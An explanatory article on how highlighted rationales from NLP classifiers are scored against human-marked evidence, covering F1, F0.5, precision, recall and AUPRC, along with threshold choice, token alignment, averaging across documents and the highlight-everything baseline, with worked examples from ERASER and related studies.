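# Scoring highlighted rationales against human evidence: F1, F0.5, precision, recall and mean average precision

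## Highlighted rationales and the human marks they are scored against

A highlighted rationale is the set of words in a text that a model marks as evidence for its decision. A classifier that labels a movie review favourable might highlight "enchanting" and a phrase about the lead actor, but not the plot summary. Researchers in natural language processing usually judge such a highlight by comparing it with the words that people marked in the same review and counting the matches. They use those counts to compute a score, most often F1, which combines precision (how much of the highlight people also marked) with recall (how much of what people marked the highlight covers). Other scores computed from the same model outputs can rank the models differently.

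### Tokens and the people who mark them

The unit of counting is the token. *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026), a set of Boston University course slides, defines tokens as the units of input to a language model, usually smaller than words. Rationale scoring tends to use larger tokens. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of texts with human-marked evidence, splits its documents with spaCy, a software library whose tokens are roughly words and punctuation marks. "The romance was enchanting." then has five tokens, including the full stop. If a person marks the four words but not the full stop, the mark is recorded as 1 1 1 1 0. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) uses this representation, a binary mask over the text. The tokens marked 1 are the evidence tokens, and their share of the text is the evidence rate.

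Movie reviews are the classic case. For *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) took 2,000 reviews, half positive and half negative, and one of the three put the persuasive phrases in bold in 1,800 of them. Under their guidelines, annotators justified a positive label by highlighting the most important words that would tell someone to see the movie, and a negative label by highlighting words that would put someone off. Annotators could skim plot summaries. They had to mark enough to be convincing, but the guidelines added, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." The annotated reviews had a mean of 8.55 highlighted phrases each. Zaidan and colleagues called each phrase a "rationale", whereas later work mostly uses the word for the whole set of marked tokens. Carton and colleagues calculated that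 this set covers 11.3% of a typical review, which is about 774 tokens long.

Zaidan and colleagues wanted the marks for training, to show a learning algorithm why a review belonged to its class as well as which class it was. This raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% at the largest training size. A few missed phrases do little harm in training, but they matter more when the same marks are used for scoring, because a model then loses points for highlighting a persuasive phrase that the annotator skipped.

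People also differ in how much they mark. In a smaller study by the same team, four annotators averaged between 5.02 and 11.36 phrases per review. The most thorough annotator marked at least part of 80% of the phrases chosen by the least thorough, who marked at least part of only 40% of the most thorough annotator's phrases. Occasionally two people used the same words to support opposite labels. One annotator took a passage beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise, while another highlighted part of it as evidence for a negative verdict. A model's score therefore depends to some extent on which annotator's marks are used for comparison.

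### Yes-or-no marks and graded scores

Some models produce their own mask. In a common design, an extractor selects tokens and a predictor then predicts the label from those tokens alone. Each token is either selected or not, so the model's mask can be compared directly with the human mask.

Most explanation methods give each token a number instead. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes this as the most common form of highlight and lists the main ways of getting the numbers. One can delete or replace a token and measure how much the output changes, or use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's internal representation. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Attention weights, which a network already computes to combine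 information from different tokens, can also be used.

Turning these token scores into a highlight requires a threshold, the score above which a token counts as highlighted. A metric such as average precision needs no threshold because it works on the ranking of tokens directly.

Human marks can also be continuous rather than binary. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares majority-vote masks with versions that keep a weight for each token, using social media posts that three people had annotated. The majority vote is the usual choice, but it hides disagreement between the annotators.

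### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Precision, recall, F1, F0.5 and average precision measure only plausibility when they are computed against human marks, but agreement with those marks is easy to mistake for evidence of faithfulness.

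Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews mentioning a certain director are nearly always favourable, and its output depends mostly on that name. A faithful rationale would mark the name, but the annotator reasonably marked "enchanting". Scored against the annotator's choice, the faithful rationale gets zero, while a misleading one that marks "enchanting" gets a perfect score.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also worry about what happens when readers mistake a persuasive explanation for a faithful one. In their hypothetical example, which they do not test, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation,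 may be worse placed than one who sees no explanation.

Overlap with human highlights is an indirect measure even of plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes two ways to measure whether an explanation convinces people, which are to compare it with human highlights or to ask them. The results can differ because an annotator who marks a review is justifying a label and has never seen the model's highlight. Some researchers use both methods. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) reports token F1 for the words its model picks out of tweets, and also tests whether people can name a tweet's class from the rationale.

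Human marks may also omit words that a model needs, so a rationale could match them perfectly and still leave out much of what the model relied on. Carton and colleagues fed models only the words that people had marked and found that the original prediction often did not survive. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction survives, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the task was to check a claim about the release year of the album *No Way Out*, but the annotator had not marked the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tried overall, had lower sufficiency on human rationales than simpler classifiers did in five of six datasets.

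### Precision, recall and F1

Once the model's rationale and the human marks are both masks, scoring them means counting tokens. A true positive (TP) is a token that both the model and the annotators marked. A false positive (FP) is one that only the model marked, a false negative (FN) is one that only the annotators marked, and a true negative is one that neither marked.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

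Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The first fraction divides by the number of highlighted tokens, and the second by the number of evidence tokens. Both measures come from the study of search systems, where the items are documents and the task is to find the relevant ones. Cleverdon had listed them among six measurable qualities of a retrieval system by 1966, according to van Rijsbergen's chapter *Evaluation*.

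It is tempting to average the two. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze's textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) explains why that goes wrong: a search engine that returns every document has a recall of 1, so its ordinary average is at least one half however useless the results are. F1 is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the smaller of the two numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

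If one document in 10,000 is relevant, a search engine that returns everything gets an F1 of about 0.02%. In movie reviews, roughly one token in nine is evidence, so F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, penalizes a system much less for highlighting everything.

F1 also has a form that uses only counts. The harmonic mean is 2 divided by (1/precision + 1/recall). The first of those terms is highlighted tokens / TP and the second is evidence tokens / TP, so the whole expression reduces to:

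F1 = 2TP / (evidence tokens + highlighted tokens)

The annotators fix the number of evidence tokens, so two models' F-measures on the same document can differ only because of how many tokens each model highlights and how many of those are correct. The F-measure leaves out true negatives, so a model gets no direct credit for leaving the plot summary unmarked, although highlighting it would enlarge the denominator and lower the score. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) trace this omission to the measure's origin in search, where the number of irrelevant documents correctly ignored is unimportant. They consider the measure a poor fit for problems where both classes matter, and they find little theoretical justification for using the harmonic mean.

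Suppose annotators marked 12 tokens in a 100-token document, an evidence rate close to that of the movie reviews. Model A highlights 90 tokens, including 11 of the 12 that annotators marked. Model B highlights 10 tokens, including 2 of the 12.

| | Highlighted | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 11 | 79 | 1 | 0.122 | 0.917 | 0.216 |
| Model B | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.182 |

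In the count form, A's F1 is 22/102 and B's is 4/22, so A scores higher even though it marks nine-tenths of the text. A's precision is barely above the 0.12 expected from marking tokens at random, and its highlights would tell a reader almost nothing about why the classifier labeled the review positive. B is not a good model either, since it misses ten of the twelve evidence tokens, but one in five of the tokens it marks is evidence, against about one in eight for A. F0.5, which gives precision more weight than F1 does, ranks B first.

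Plain accuracy would not settle the comparison between A and B, because a model that highlighted nothing would label 88 of the 100 tokens correctly, more than B (82) or A (20).

### The metrics in ERASER

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) did much to make token-level F1 common in this field. DeYoung and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2019 and published it in 2020. They put seven datasets, including the movie reviews, into one format and proposed a set of metrics to go with them.

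For models that output a mask, they measured token precision, recall and F1. They also wanted to score whole phrases, but thought exact matching was too harsh because one extra word spoils the match while rarely changing the meaning. They instead used intersection over union (IOU), which is the number of tokens two phrases share divided by the number they cover together, and counted a match if it was above 0.5. The F1 computed from those matches is called the IOU F1. For models that output scores, they varied the threshold and computed the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is closely related to average precision.

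In their first results, token F1 and IOU F1 ranked two versions of the same model in opposite order. On the movie reviews, an extract-then-predict model reached a token F1 of 0.285 when trained on human marks and 0.322 when trained without them. Its IOU F1 was 0.124 with human marks and 0.012 without. The hired annotators averaged a token F1 of 0.799 on these reviews, which is somewhat generous because they were scored against their own majority vote.

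ERASER also has faithfulness metrics, which need no human marks. One of them, comprehensiveness, measures how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted tokens are removed. DeYoung and colleagues compared several scoring methods on a single movie-review classifier. Attention weights agreed better with the annotators than LIME did, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280, while random scores got 0.259. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. Choosing between the two methods by their agreement with human marks would therefore have favored attention, even though its top tokens mattered less to the classifier by this test.

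DeYoung and colleagues did not claim to have found the best metrics, and said they hoped for further work on the question. Token F1 and AUPRC are both still used in 2026, for instance in Muscato and colleagues' hate speech experiments. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers from a language model affects explanations, also uses AUPRC, but computes F1 on the top 10% to 50% of features because there was no validation set on which to choose a threshold.

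## Turning token scores into highlights and counting the matches

To turn a model's token scores into a figure such as F1, researchers have to choose a threshold, align the model's tokens with the words that people marked, combine results across documents, and decide how to handle documents with nothing to count. Any of these decisions can change which model scores highest, yet a paper may describe them in a single sentence or only in its code.

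### Lining up the tokens

BERT, the language model behind many of these classifiers, splits less common words into pieces. Suppose such a model splits "enchanting" into "en", "chant" and "ing", and an explanation method scores them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The annotator marked one word, so the researcher has to combine the three scores into one. The maximum is 0.7, the sum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the word is highlighted if the researcher uses the maximum or the sum, but not the mean. Taking the maximum makes sense when one piece carries most of the meaning, but it slightly favours long words, because a word in four pieces has four chances of a high score.

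Another option is to keep the pieces and split the human marks to match. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) did this in *ferret*, a Python library that runs several explanation methods on a classifier and scores the results. If a person marked a word, every piece of it counts as evidence. A model that highlights only "chant" then gets one true positive and two false negatives, whereas word-level scoring with the maximum would give it full credit. Two classifiers that split words differently will also have different numbers of evidence tokens for the same review.

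Users of the ferret library enter the human marks as a list of zeros and ones, one for each of the model's tokens. For the example sentence "I love your style!", the *Benchmarking* page of ferret's user guide suggests "love" and the exclamation mark as the evidence, but the code below marks only "love". A model that highlights exactly "love" and the exclamation mark has an F1 of 1 under the guide's description and 0.67 under its code.

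BERT-style models also add special tokens at the start and end of the input. No annotator can mark these tokens, but explanation methods may still score them highly, in which case they can displace real words from the highlight. ferret gives both positions a zero in the human marks by default, and its scoring code has a setting that removes them from the marks and the scores before counting.

Other adjustments depend on the dataset. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, tested a model that classifies a text and scores its tokens in the same pass. BERT can take only 510 tokens of text at once, fewer than the average movie review has, so they cut long texts into segments that overlapped by 100 tokens and blended the scores. In INAS, a set of scientific abstracts on invasive species, human marks never cross a sentence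 boundary, so they set the score of each sentence's last token, normally a full stop, to zero. They did this for every method, and it generally raised agreement with the human marks a little, so their INAS figures are not quite comparable with those from a study that skipped the step.

### Choosing how much to highlight

The simplest rule is to highlight every token that scores above a fixed threshold, usually 0.5. This suits a model that outputs the probability that each token is evidence, but it suits most other scores badly. For example, ferret by default divides each token's score by the sum of the absolute scores in the text, to put different methods on the same scale. The absolute values then add up to 1, so no more than one token can be above 0.5.

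Attanasio and colleagues give the example "Great movie for a great nap!", which their classifier rated positive with 92% confidence. SHAP, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to the output, gave each "great" a score of 0.35, "movie" 0.12, and every other token 0.06 or less. A threshold of 0.5 highlights nothing, 0.3 highlights both uses of "great", and 0.1 adds "movie". In a review of several hundred tokens, the same total is split among many more tokens, so a threshold that works for a tweet will usually be too high for a review.

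A researcher can instead tune the threshold by trying many values on development documents (texts with human marks, kept apart from the test set) and keeping the one that scores best. Tuning for F1 favors long highlights, because a weak ranking tends to reach its highest F1 at a low threshold. Two methods tuned separately may then highlight very different amounts of text, and the difference between their F1 scores may reflect length more than how well they rank the words.

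Tuning also assumes that people marked the development and test documents in the same way, but for ERASER's movie reviews they did not. The original annotators, who did not have to mark everything, marked 7.45% of the tokens in the validation reviews. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive marks for 50 validation reviews, and these covered 19.1% of the tokens. The test reviews also have exhaustive marks, so a threshold that fits the original validation marks will tend to give highlights that are too short for the test. Brinner and Zarrieß faced this mismatch when choosing which version of each model to test. For the abstracts, they used classification performance and the mean of five agreement scores. For the movie reviews, the only agreement score they kept was the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no threshold.

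Researchers can avoid tuning by fixing the length in advance. If people mark 12% of the tokens in a dataset, every method highlights its top-scoring 12%, with a rule for breaking ties at the cut-off. All methods then highlight the same number of tokens in a given document, so their scores depend only on the number of true positives. Precision, recall, F1 and F0.5 therefore rank the methods in the same order on that document. The percentage has to come from the dataset being used because evidence rates vary widely. In ERASER's training data, they range from 1.34% for reports of medical trials to 27.3% for e-SNLI, a collection of short sentence pairs.

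Some researchers highlight a fixed number of tokens instead of a percentage. DeYoung and colleagues set this number, k, to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, and highlighted the k highest-scoring tokens. They used this rule for faithfulness tests, and Attanasio and colleagues adopted it for token F1. Unlike a percentage, a fixed number covers a larger share of a short document than of a long one. In ERASER's training data, the average movie review has about 72 evidence tokens, which would be 36% of a 200-token review.

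Attanasio and colleagues also include only tokens with positive scores in the highlight, because a negative score means the token pushed the classifier away from the label. A highlight can therefore contain fewer tokens than requested. In the sentence about the nap, LIME gave positive scores to only three of the seven tokens, so its top-five highlight has three tokens, while SHAP's has five because six of its scores were positive.

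Finally, k can be set for each document to the number of evidence tokens that annotators marked in it. If annotators marked 12 tokens, the model highlights its top 12. False positives and false negatives are then equal in number, so precision, recall, F1 and F0.5 all equal the number of true positives divided by k. Because the annotations fix the number of highlights, a model can't raise its scores by highlighting too many tokens.

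The drawback is that k is unknown for a new review until a person has marked it. Matched-length scoring is a fair test of how a method ranks tokens, but it does not test the highlight that a user would see. It also does not penalize a method that cannot distinguish a review with three persuasive words from one with a hundred, because the scoring supplies the right length for both.

### Nineteen lengths or one

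Brinner and Zarrieß report one score that averages over many lengths and another that uses the matched length. For the first, Token-F1, they highlight the top 5% of tokens and compute F1, repeat this in steps of five percentage points up to 95%, and take the mean of the 19 values. For the second, D-Token-F1 (the D is for "discrete"), they highlight as many tokens as the annotators marked in that document and compute F1 once. They introduce D-Token-F1 as the better guide to prediction quality in absolute terms.

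A random highlight as long as the human evidence has an expected F1 equal to the fraction of tokens marked as evidence. Random scores got a D-Token-F1 of 0.222 on the abstracts, so people marked about 22% of a typical abstract. Fifteen of the 19 highlights behind Token-F1 are longer than that. Even a perfect ranking, with every evidence token at the top, loses precision in those fifteen and recall in the other four. For a document with 22% evidence, a perfect ranking has a Token-F1 of about 0.60 and a random one about 0.28, compared with 1 and 0.22 on D-Token-F1. Token-F1 therefore puts all the methods in a narrower range, and it mostly measures how they perform when they highlight more than a person would.

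The two scores put some methods in a different order. These are results for the abstracts, with each method's rank among the twelve that learned without human marks:

| | Token-F1 | Rank | D-Token-F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinner and Zarrieß's model | 0.362 | 1 | 0.416 | 1 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.301 | 5 | 0.320 | 4 |
| A2R | 0.287 | 7 | 0.264 | 11 |
| Occlusion | 0.277 | 11 | 0.294 | 6 |
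| Random scores | 0.255 | | 0.222 | |
| Model trained on human marks | 0.406 | | 0.509 | |

Occlusion is a deletion method that hides a few neighbouring tokens at a time. A2R is an extract-then-predict model. A2R scores higher than occlusion on Token-F1 but much lower on D-Token-F1, probably because occlusion's highest-scoring tokens included more of the evidence, while its ranking further down was poor. I would not give much weight to the exact ranks.

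Several of the gaps are around 0.01, and Brinner and Zarrieß note that classification results on this dataset vary between training runs. On the movie reviews, the two scores give the same ranking except that two pairs of neighbouring methods change places.

The choice of score also affects how close the leading model comes to the model trained on human marks. On the abstracts, the leading model reaches 89% of the other's Token-F1 but 82% of its D-Token-F1.

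### Combining documents

There are two common ways to get one F1 for a test set of many documents. Pooling (also called micro-averaging) adds up the true positives, highlighted tokens and evidence tokens over all documents and computes one F1 from the totals. Per-document averaging (macro-averaging) computes an F1 for each document and takes the mean.

Suppose a short review has 10 evidence tokens and a long one has 90, and two models each highlight as many tokens as the annotators did. F1 is then the share of evidence tokens that each model finds.

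| | Short review | Long review | Mean of the two F1s | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 9 of 10 (0.90) | 27 of 90 (0.30) | 0.60 | 36 of 100 (0.36) |
| Model D | 2 of 10 (0.20) | 54 of 90 (0.60) | 0.40 | 56 of 100 (0.56) |

Model C has the higher per-document average, and Model D has the higher pooled score. Because the highlights and human marks have the same length here, pooling gives the long review nine times the weight of the short one. Per-document averaging gives the two reviews equal weight, which suits a reader who looks at one explanation at a time, but it is noisier for short texts. If a sentence has one evidence token and the model highlights one token, F1 can only be 0 or 1.

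When scores are averaged across documents, mean F1 can also be lower than both mean precision and mean recall without any error in the calculation. DeYoung and colleagues report how well individual annotators agreed with the majority vote on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Mean precision was 0.647, mean recall 0.726 and mean F1 0.617. The F1 for a single document is never lower than both its precision and its recall. But documents with high precision and very low recall, or the reverse, have a low F1, and they can bring mean F1 below the other two means.

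In ferret, the function that combines results uses the per-document average unless the user asks for pooling. Another method used to run on a whole sample of documents and set k to the dataset's average human rationale length, as described in the 2022 paper. The line that sets k is still in the source code, but the method now stops with a deprecation notice before reaching it. The advice in the notice is for users to score each explanation and average the results themselves. Users who do this without passing in k get the library's general default, which is not based on the dataset.

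*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a newer toolkit with eight explanation methods, keeps the token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC metrics from ERASER. On the movie reviews, SHAP did best on these plausibility metrics and DeepLift did best overall on faithfulness. The paper refers readers to the original publications for the mathematics and does not report how many tokens each method highlighted, so readers cannot tell how much SHAP's token F1 depends on that number.

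### Documents with nothing to count

If a model highlights nothing, precision is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If people marked nothing, recall is undefined for the same reason, and average precision is undefined because there are no evidence tokens to rank. The count form of F1 is 0 when only one of the two masks is empty and undefined when both are.

In some datasets, many documents have no evidence tokens. In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, annotators marked words only in posts they considered hateful or offensive, so the normal posts have no evidence tokens. A researcher can leave these posts out, score them all as 0, or give the model a 1 when it highlights nothing and a 0 otherwise. Suppose 20 of 100 posts have no evidence, and a model averages an F1 of 0.50 on the other 80 and highlights nothing in 15 of the 20. Its average is 0.50 if the researcher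 leaves the 20 posts out, 0.40 if they all count as 0, and 0.55 if the 15 posts with no highlights count as 1.

DeYoung and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by dropping commonsense questions that had no rationale and medical prompts with no located evidence. This keeps the metrics well defined, but they then don't penalize a model for highlighting words in texts where a person would have marked none.

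ferret returns an F1 of 0 when a method selects no tokens. It has no special rule for a document without evidence. Recall comes out as "not a number", but the F1 function checks first whether precision is 0, finds that it is, and returns 0. A model that correctly highlights nothing therefore gets the same F1 as a model that highlights the whole post. Even the way a user enters the marks matters. A list of zeros leads to a score of 0, whereas ferret treats an empty list as a missing rationale and skips the plausibility metrics for that document.

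Empty highlights also turn up when training goes wrong. Brinner and Zarrieß found that strengthening a common penalty, meant to make extract-then-predict models select longer phrases, soon led them to select either every word or none. These two failures get very different F1 scores. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues report a token F1 of 0.000 for an extract-then-predict model whose training had broken down. People marked 17.4% of the dataset's training text, and at that rate selecting every word would give an F1 of about 0.30. A working model that chose whole sentences as evidence scored 0.140.

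## Why F1 rewards highlighting most of the text

On MultiRC, selecting every word would give an F1 of about 0.30, more than twice the score of a working model that chose whole sentences. This results from how F1 is calculated, so it can happen on any dataset.

### Highlighting everything, or highlighting at random

A model that marks every token misses no evidence, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the evidence rate, p, because that is the share of all tokens that annotators marked. Its F1 is therefore:

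F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This score is the highlight-everything baseline. In the 100-token document with 12 evidence tokens, it is 24/112, or 0.214. Model B highlighted 10 tokens, got 2 right, and scored 0.182, below the baseline. Model A highlighted 90 tokens and scored 0.216, barely above it.

Now suppose a model marks tokens at random, with a highlight rate of r. On average its precision is still p, its recall is r, and its F1 is about:

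F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

This is the exact average if the model always marks the same number of tokens. It is slightly off if a separate coin toss decides each token, because the number of marked tokens then varies. With an evidence rate of 12%, the formula gives:

| Highlight rate | 5% | 12% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
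| Recall | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.071 | 0.120 | 0.162 | 0.194 | 0.207 | 0.214 |

For a fixed p, F1 always rises with r. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by r gives 2p / (1 + p/r), and a larger r makes p/r smaller. A random model that marks as much text as people do could raise its F1 by almost 80% by marking everything.

Flach and Kull's *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (2015) proves this for the whole F-beta family and concludes that a model should have to beat the rule that marks everything, not just random guessing. It also notes that any model whose precision or recall is below the evidence rate loses to that rule. A model can still lose when both are above the evidence rate, as Model B does with a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.167 against a rate of 0.12.

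### When one more token raises the score

In practice, models usually add or drop a few tokens rather than switch from their own highlight to the whole text. The count form of F1, 2TP / (evidence tokens + highlighted tokens), shows when adding a token raises the score.

Suppose the model highlights one more token, and that token has a chance q of being evidence. The denominator grows by 1 whatever happens, while the number of true positives grows by q on average. The new expected score is:

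2(TP + q) / (evidence tokens + highlighted tokens + 1)

Cross-multiplying shows that this is higher than the old score when:

q > TP / (evidence tokens + highlighted tokens) = F1 / 2

So an extra token raises expected F1 whenever its chance of being evidence is more than half the current F1. (For F0.5 the bar is four-fifths of the current score.)

Adding a token raises Model B's expected F1 if the token's chance of being evidence is above half the current F1, or 0.091. B has left 90 tokens unmarked, and 10 of them are evidence, so a random one has a 0.111 chance. Adding 20 random tokens would raise B's expected F1 from 0.182 to 0.201. Adding all 90 would raise it to 0.214, while precision would fall from 0.20 to 0.12. If B ranks the remaining tokens better than chance, adding the highest-ranked ones first would raise F1 faster.

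If B had found 3 evidence tokens among its 10, random additions would lower its expected F1. Its F1 would be 0.273, so an added token would need more than a 0.136 chance of being evidence to raise the expected score. Only 9 of the other 90 tokens would be evidence, a chance of 0.10. In general, random additions help exactly when a model's F1 is below the highlight-everything baseline, because the expected score moves only toward that baseline as tokens are added.

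This is why weak models gain most from long highlights. A model with an F1 of 0.8 raises its score only by adding tokens that are more than 40% likely to be evidence. At an F1 of 0.2, the threshold is 10%, which the average token exceeds in many datasets. In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, Caines and colleagues, 2023), one trained model had the highest F1 on two datasets by marking most tokens.

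The calculation for Model B is exact because the annotators' total is known. Before anyone has annotated a text, that total is also uncertain, and "expected F1" can mean either the F1 of the expected counts or the average F1 over all possible outcomes. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) distinguish the two in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*. For example, if a text has two tokens, each with an independent 50% chance of being evidence, highlighting both gives 0.67 by the first definition and 0.58 by the second. The rule above fits the first definition exactly, and the difference between the two becomes small in long texts.

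### The best threshold for F1

The same reasoning gives the best threshold for a model that scores every token. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derived it for classifiers in general. The result is simplest when scores are calibrated, which means, for example, that 30% of the tokens with a score of 0.3 are evidence. The threshold that maximizes F1 is then half the maximum F1. Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues had derived a similar result in 2013.

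The proof divides the range of scores into narrow bands and considers one band at a time, holding the decisions for the others fixed. Highlighting the tokens in a band raises F1 if the ratio of evidence to non-evidence tokens in that band is at least TP / (TP + FP + FN). This condition applies whether or not the scores are calibrated. If they are, the ratio in a band with score s is s / (1 − s), and the condition simplifies to s ≥ F1/2.

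For calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach, so it can't exceed 0.5 and is far lower for weak models. If the highest F1 a model can reach is 0.30, the threshold is 0.15, and the highlight that maximizes F1 includes tokens with an 85% chance of being irrelevant.

The threshold also depends on the other tokens in the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If every other item has a lower probability, the rule selects it. If a large number of other items have a probability of 0.5, the maximum F1 is close to 2/3, the threshold is about 1/3, and the rule leaves it out. So the same word with the same probability could belong in the highlight for one collection of reviews but not for another.

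The extreme case is a model that gives every token the same score. Lipton and colleagues call this an uninformative classifier and prove that it maximizes expected F1 by marking every token, however rare the evidence is. Since the scores are all equal, the only choice is how many tokens to mark. If a fraction p of the tokens are evidence and the model marks c tokens, it can expect pc true positives. Its expected F1 is then 2pc / (evidence tokens + c), which increases with c until every token is marked.

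This behavior appeared in a system that assigned subject headings to biomedical articles, choosing from 26,853 headings. Its developers had compressed the data to speed up training, which can erase the signal from very rare words. They then set a separate threshold for each heading to maximize the average F1 across headings. The system assigned several rare headings, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The best F1 it could reach for "Platypus" was about 0.0005, so the threshold was about 0.0002. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.916 and the threshold was 0.458. The average F1 over thousands of headings can be fairly high even when the system assigns some of them far too often. If researchers tuned a threshold for each class in a rationale model, the model could likewise highlight nearly everything for any class whose evidence it could not find.

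Researchers find thresholds by trial and error, and with too little data they can choose a bad one. A threshold that marks a single token may look best if that token happens to be evidence. Lipton and colleagues show that, for an uninformative model, this risk persists while the sample has fewer than (1 − p)/p² tokens, where p is the evidence rate. At a rate of 12%, that is about 61 tokens. At 1.34%, the rate in ERASER's medical trial reports, it is about 5,500 tokens, slightly more than one average report. Most development sets are much larger, so tuning should normally find the low threshold.

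The half-F1 rule doesn't apply to uncalibrated scores. *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) describes a model that highlights words as evidence for a decision. Because evidence was rare, each evidence token counted 18.1 times as much as each non-evidence token during training. The thresholds that maximized word F1 for two versions of the model were 0.79 and 0.74, both above the rule's limit of 0.5. This weighting inflates the scores. If they were otherwise calibrated, a score of 0.79 would correspond to a probability of about 0.17. A high threshold therefore doesn't show that the model highlights selectively, and the highlight rate is a better guide.

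### Evidence rates and what they do to F1

The baseline depends only on the evidence rate, which varies enormously between datasets. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, list the average number of tokens and of human-marked tokens for three datasets, which is enough to calculate the baseline for each. The last column of the table adds an imaginary model that finds 60% of the evidence tokens and wrongly marks 10% of the others on every dataset.

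| | Tokens per text | Evidence tokens | Evidence rate | Highlight-everything F1 | F1 of the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 834.9 | 56.18 | 7% | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 27.4 | 5.3 | 19% | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Tweet sentiment | 20.5 | 9.99 | 49% | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The imaginary model gets its highest F1 on the tweets, where it barely beats marking everything, and its lowest on the movie reviews, where it scores three times as high as marking everything. An F1 of 0.5 would be excellent on the reviews but worse than marking everything on the tweets, so an F1 is hard to interpret without the dataset's evidence rate.

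*Learning to Explain* (2026), for example, created training data by using a language model to highlight important words in SST-2, a set of short movie-review excerpts. The chosen prompt reached a token F1 of 0.66, with a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77. Marking everything in the tweets also scores 0.66. On SST-2, the prompt beats marking everything only if the evidence rate is below about 49%. It may well be, since Carton and colleagues put the rate at 34.6% for a related version of the dataset, but we can't tell from the F1 alone.

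A dataset's rate can differ between sources, so looking it up by name is not always safe. For e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues' counts give 19%, Carton and colleagues report 25.2%, and ERASER's training data has 27.3%. The corresponding baselines are 0.32, 0.40 and 0.43. The rate depends on how the text is split into tokens and how the average is taken. In Carton and colleagues' version of FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the average text has 320.7 tokens and the average rationale has 53.6. Dividing the second number by the first gives 17%, but the average of the individual texts' rates is 24%. The 17% figure suits a pooled F1. For a per-document F1, it is safest to score the all-ones mask on each document and average the results.

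The share of tokens that people mark can also differ between classes within a dataset. In e-SNLI, people marked close to 40% of the tokens when one sentence followed from the other, but 16% when the pair was neutral. Highlighting every token therefore gives a baseline F1 of about 0.57 for the first class and 0.28 for the second. A model that scored 0.45 on both would be well below the first baseline and well above the second.

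Some of the first ERASER results that DeYoung and colleagues published look different when compared with the baseline. The next table shows the lowest and highest nonzero token F1 among the models that output a mask.

| | Evidence rate | Highlight-everything F1 | Lowest token F1 | Highest token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical trial reports | 1.34% | 0.03 | 0.123 | 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 6.64% | 0.12 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
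| MultiRC | 17.4% | 0.30 | 0.140 | 0.456 |
| Movie reviews | 19.1% | 0.32 | 0.139 | 0.322 |
| FEVER | 20.0% | 0.33 | 0.234 | 0.812 |
| Commonsense questions | 26.6% | 0.42 | 0.331 | 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 27.3% | 0.43 | 0.379 | 0.701 |

The baselines are approximate because DeYoung and colleagues do not give evidence rates for the test sets. The rates come from the training data, except the movie-review rate, which comes from 50 exhaustively marked validation reviews whose marks are closer to those in the test set. Even so, the lowest score in the table, 0.123 on the medical reports, is well above its baseline. Exhaustive marking of a subset of those reports gave an evidence rate of 4.47%, which would put the baseline at 0.09, still below the model's score. The e-SNLI model's score of 0.379 is about three times as high as the medical-report score, but it is lower than the score for marking every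 word in e-SNLI.

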